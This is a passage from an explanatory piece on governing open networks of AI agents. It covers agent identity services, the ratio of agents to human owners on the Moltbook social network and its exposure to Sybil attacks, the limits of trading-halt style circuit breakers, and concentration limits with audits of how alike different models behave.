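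Agent identity needs an institution that doesn't exist yet. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt as a model, a service that made secure websites almost universal by issuing free certificates automatically. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows why such an institution is needed. Security researchers found more than 1.5 million agents there but could identify only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Any reputation system there is therefore open to a Sybil attack, in which one person manipulates the system by using many identities.

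Trading halts work on a stock exchange because the exchange can stop all trading on its own platform. In an open network of agents, a cascade may run through several marketplaces and registries, and Reid and colleagues note that no single operator can stop it. Who would be liable for the interruption is also unclear. An operator that halted orders to stop a price spiral in office furniture might also delay a hospital's order for blood bags. The rules would therefore need exceptions, and attackers would try to qualify for them.

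Concentration limits are the most demanding measure for companies. Nagaraj and Lee favour reducing dependence on any single model before something goes wrong, and they explain why companies won't do enough of this voluntarily. A company that avoids the most popular model bears all the disadvantages of using a different one, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. But results from Ross and colleagues suggest that a rule based on providers' names could miss the models that behave most alike. Ross and colleagues propose auditing how strongly different models' behaviour correlates. A regulator would also need to know how many companies use each model, and it could begin to find out by requiring every incident report to name the model involved.
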